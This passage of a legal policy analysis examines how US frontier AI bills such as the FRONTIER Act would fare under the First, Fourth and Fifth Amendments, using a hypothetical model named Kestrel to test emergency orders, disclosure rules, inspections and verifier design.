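Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can act earlier, and his emergency orders can cover training and internal use as well as release. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Kestrel's developer on October 13, a week before launch, and the developer requests a hearing that day. The Secretary has until November 12 to decide. If he issues a final order on that date, it lasts until February 10 unless he renews or rescinds it. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days of the filing.

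Before November 12, no court could suspend the order unless the developer claimed that the emergency section, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, was unconstitutional. That exception does not clearly cover a claim that one particular order suppresses speech. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could reportedly block a model only by first showing a judge an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers better but is slower in an emergency. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

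Amodei's outline would let the government block risky training and would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply to internal use, which rules on model releases don't cover.

The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out some actions like the June letter to Anthropic, but not necessarily the letter itself, because Commerce could say it was acting on a different ground, such as the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the model. A drafter who wants to prevent this should define the forbidden action by its effect on a release and list any export controls that remain available.

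### Making developers speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, set a lenient test for requirements to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply that test to a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded services, including abortion.

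Laws that compel companies to give opinions are harder to defend under the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and extremism. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material. California argued that the reports would stay confidential, but the court did not accept that confidentiality put them outside the First Amendment.

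AI developers have had less success so far. xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. It argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block the law while the case continued. The ruling is preliminary and concerns facts about training data, so it offers limited support for requiring developers to publish judgments about catastrophic risk.

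Consider two possible clauses in a new law:

- "A developer shall file in confidence the results of each test it has run for the listed abilities."
- "A developer shall publish its opinion of the danger its model poses to society."

A court would probably uphold the first clause. Under that clause, Kestrel's developer might report that the model broke into a simulated power company's network in 14 of 20 attempts. This is a fact about a product, it helps officials protect the power grid, and reporting it does not require the developer to endorse anyone's view of AI. A court could well strike down the second clause, because it would require a company that believes Kestrel is safe to take a public position in a political argument.

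The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send unredacted copies to the Under Secretary and also to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk. The government's best defense against a compelled-speech objection is that developers have already made these assessments under their own frameworks, so the law does not dictate the conclusions. The bill would also make developers post the verifier's report on their own websites. Having the Under Secretary publish the report instead would remove much of the objection, because the government would be speaking for itself.

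### Holding back a release

Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", an order that stops speech before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher think classifying AI research would face this kind of scrutiny, and that the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

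They expect courts to treat a licensing system for models more leniently. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and they rely partly on *Bernstein*, in which a mathematician challenged export licensing for his encryption program. In 1999, an appeals court panel protected his source code but did not extend the protection to object code. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, so it is not binding. Another court also protected source code in *Junger*. The status of model weights is unsettled, and a careful drafter would assume that some protection applies.

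The best guide is then *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required theaters to submit films to a censorship board, with no firm deadline and no assurance of a quick court decision. The Supreme Court struck the system down, holding that the censor must go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof, and that any restraint before the judge rules must be brief.

Suppose the law requires Kestrel's developer to give the office the model 30 days before release. The developer submits it on September 20 and may launch on October 20 unless the office persuades a judge to extend the wait. That clause has a good chance of surviving a court challenge. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) also supports it. The Court upheld a park permit rule that gave officials up to 28 days to decide. The rule did not depend on what applicants wanted to say, and applicants could go to court after a refusal.

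A law might bar release "until the Secretary is satisfied that the model is safe". This clause sets no deadline, so the Secretary could delay a decision indefinitely, and the developer would have no refusal to appeal. If releasing a model counts as speech, a court would probably strike the clause down.

The FRONTIER Act falls between these two. Its orders have time limits and written reasons, but the developer has to sue to challenge them, and ordinary court review starts only after a final order. The government could argue that it is restricting what a model does, such as breaking into computers, rather than the ideas it expresses. A safer version would let the Secretary act at once in an emergency but require him to ask a judge for approval within a few days.

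### Inspections and trade secrets

Under *Barlow's*, the Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant if a business refuses an inspection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections of junkyards under an exception for closely regulated industries. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it declined to extend that exception to hotels and noted that it had recognized only four such industries. Frontier AI would probably not qualify because it has little regulation of its own.

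*Patel* also shows how to write the clause. The Court objected that hotel owners who refused to show police their guest registers had no chance to contest the demand before facing a penalty. An AI law could give the developer a few days to ask a judge to narrow a demand and let inspectors seek a warrant if they need to act sooner. The AI Kill Switch Act authorizes on-site inspections to confirm that a company has obeyed an order but contains neither procedure.

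Using private verifiers does not entirely avoid the problem. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches because federal rules required or authorized them. It upheld the tests anyway, partly because of the danger to public safety. The government could make a similar argument for inspecting frontier models, particularly if the statute limited who could inspect, when and for what purpose.

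The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, which can include trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a pesticide maker had given the government test data to get its products approved. The Supreme Court held that disclosing data submitted under an explicit promise of confidentiality could be a taking. It found no taking for data submitted after Congress had warned companies about possible disclosure.

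A drafter should therefore state in advance what officials will keep secret and what they may publish. The FRONTIER Act allows redactions and exempts verification reports from public records requests. It also lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, so more offices could leak them. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary access allows people to extract training data and distill the model. Testing Kestrel on its developer's premises would lower these risks, provided the testers controlled their own questions and kept their own results.

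### Writing the authority clearly

A new statute is the best way to satisfy the major questions doctrine. If Congress writes that an official "may suspend the deployment of a frontier model", the official does not have to infer that power from vague words, which is what the EPA did in *West Virginia v. EPA*.

General wording could still lead to disputes over what a law authorizes. The FRONTIER Act clearly authorizes emergency orders, but its power to set "minimum requirements" for safety frameworks is less clear. The Under Secretary might claim that this lets her cap every model's hacking ability. A developer would answer that the bill requires companies to identify their own thresholds. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would choose between these readings.

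In the same decision, the Court also accepted that a statute can expressly let an agency define a term or fill in details, within limits that judges enforce. The law could therefore direct the Under Secretary to define which abilities belong in each safety level and revise the definitions every year.

Congress also has to give the agency a principle to follow and leave the final decision to the government. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company helped calculate the charges, because the Federal Communications Commission kept control. By that reasoning, private verifiers may test Kestrel and recommend a level, but a government official should assign the level.

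### The case against passing such a law

Some opponents fear political misuse. Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'*, an opinion piece about an earlier Sanders proposal, argues that an office with the power to approve AI products would end up judging their politics. The piece is alarmist, but it rightly objects to an undefined approval standard. A statute could also make it easier for officials to extract promises from a developer after blocking its product, as happened in June.

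The FRONTIER Act would provide some protection by requiring the Secretary to send Congress each emergency order within three days and to publish final orders. Provisional orders would not have to be published, so the public might not learn the reason for a block lasting up to 45 days. Publishing those orders with redactions would help, as would a clause forbidding officials to consider the political views expressed in a model's outputs.

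A second objection is cost to smaller developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, says the bill covers only the handful of companies building the most powerful models, according to Rep. Obernolte's office. This is true of the heaviest duties, but the lowest tier has no minimum revenue. If a small frontier developer published its release report 30 days late, its maximum fine would be:

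30 × $1 million = $30 million

A court would probably impose a much smaller fine, but the threat could still scare off investors. The bill also counts the original training run when someone modifies a model, so a startup that slightly adjusts a very large open-weight model might have to ask a lawyer whether it has become a frontier developer. Limiting fines to a share of revenue and exempting minor modifications would solve most of these problems.

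Others think the largest companies would benefit. Axios reported that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large developers can afford lawyers and verifiers that a new competitor cannot, and they know more about their models than any regulator. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by placing its most expensive duties on the biggest companies.

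The bill's verifiers are more vulnerable to capture because each very large developer would choose and pay its own, and there may be only a few such developers. The government could revoke the license of a verifier that lost its independence or approved unsafe models. But the bill protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be strict. It would be better for the Under Secretary to assign verifiers in rotation and pay them from fees on developers, so that a verifier could fail Kestrel without losing its next job.
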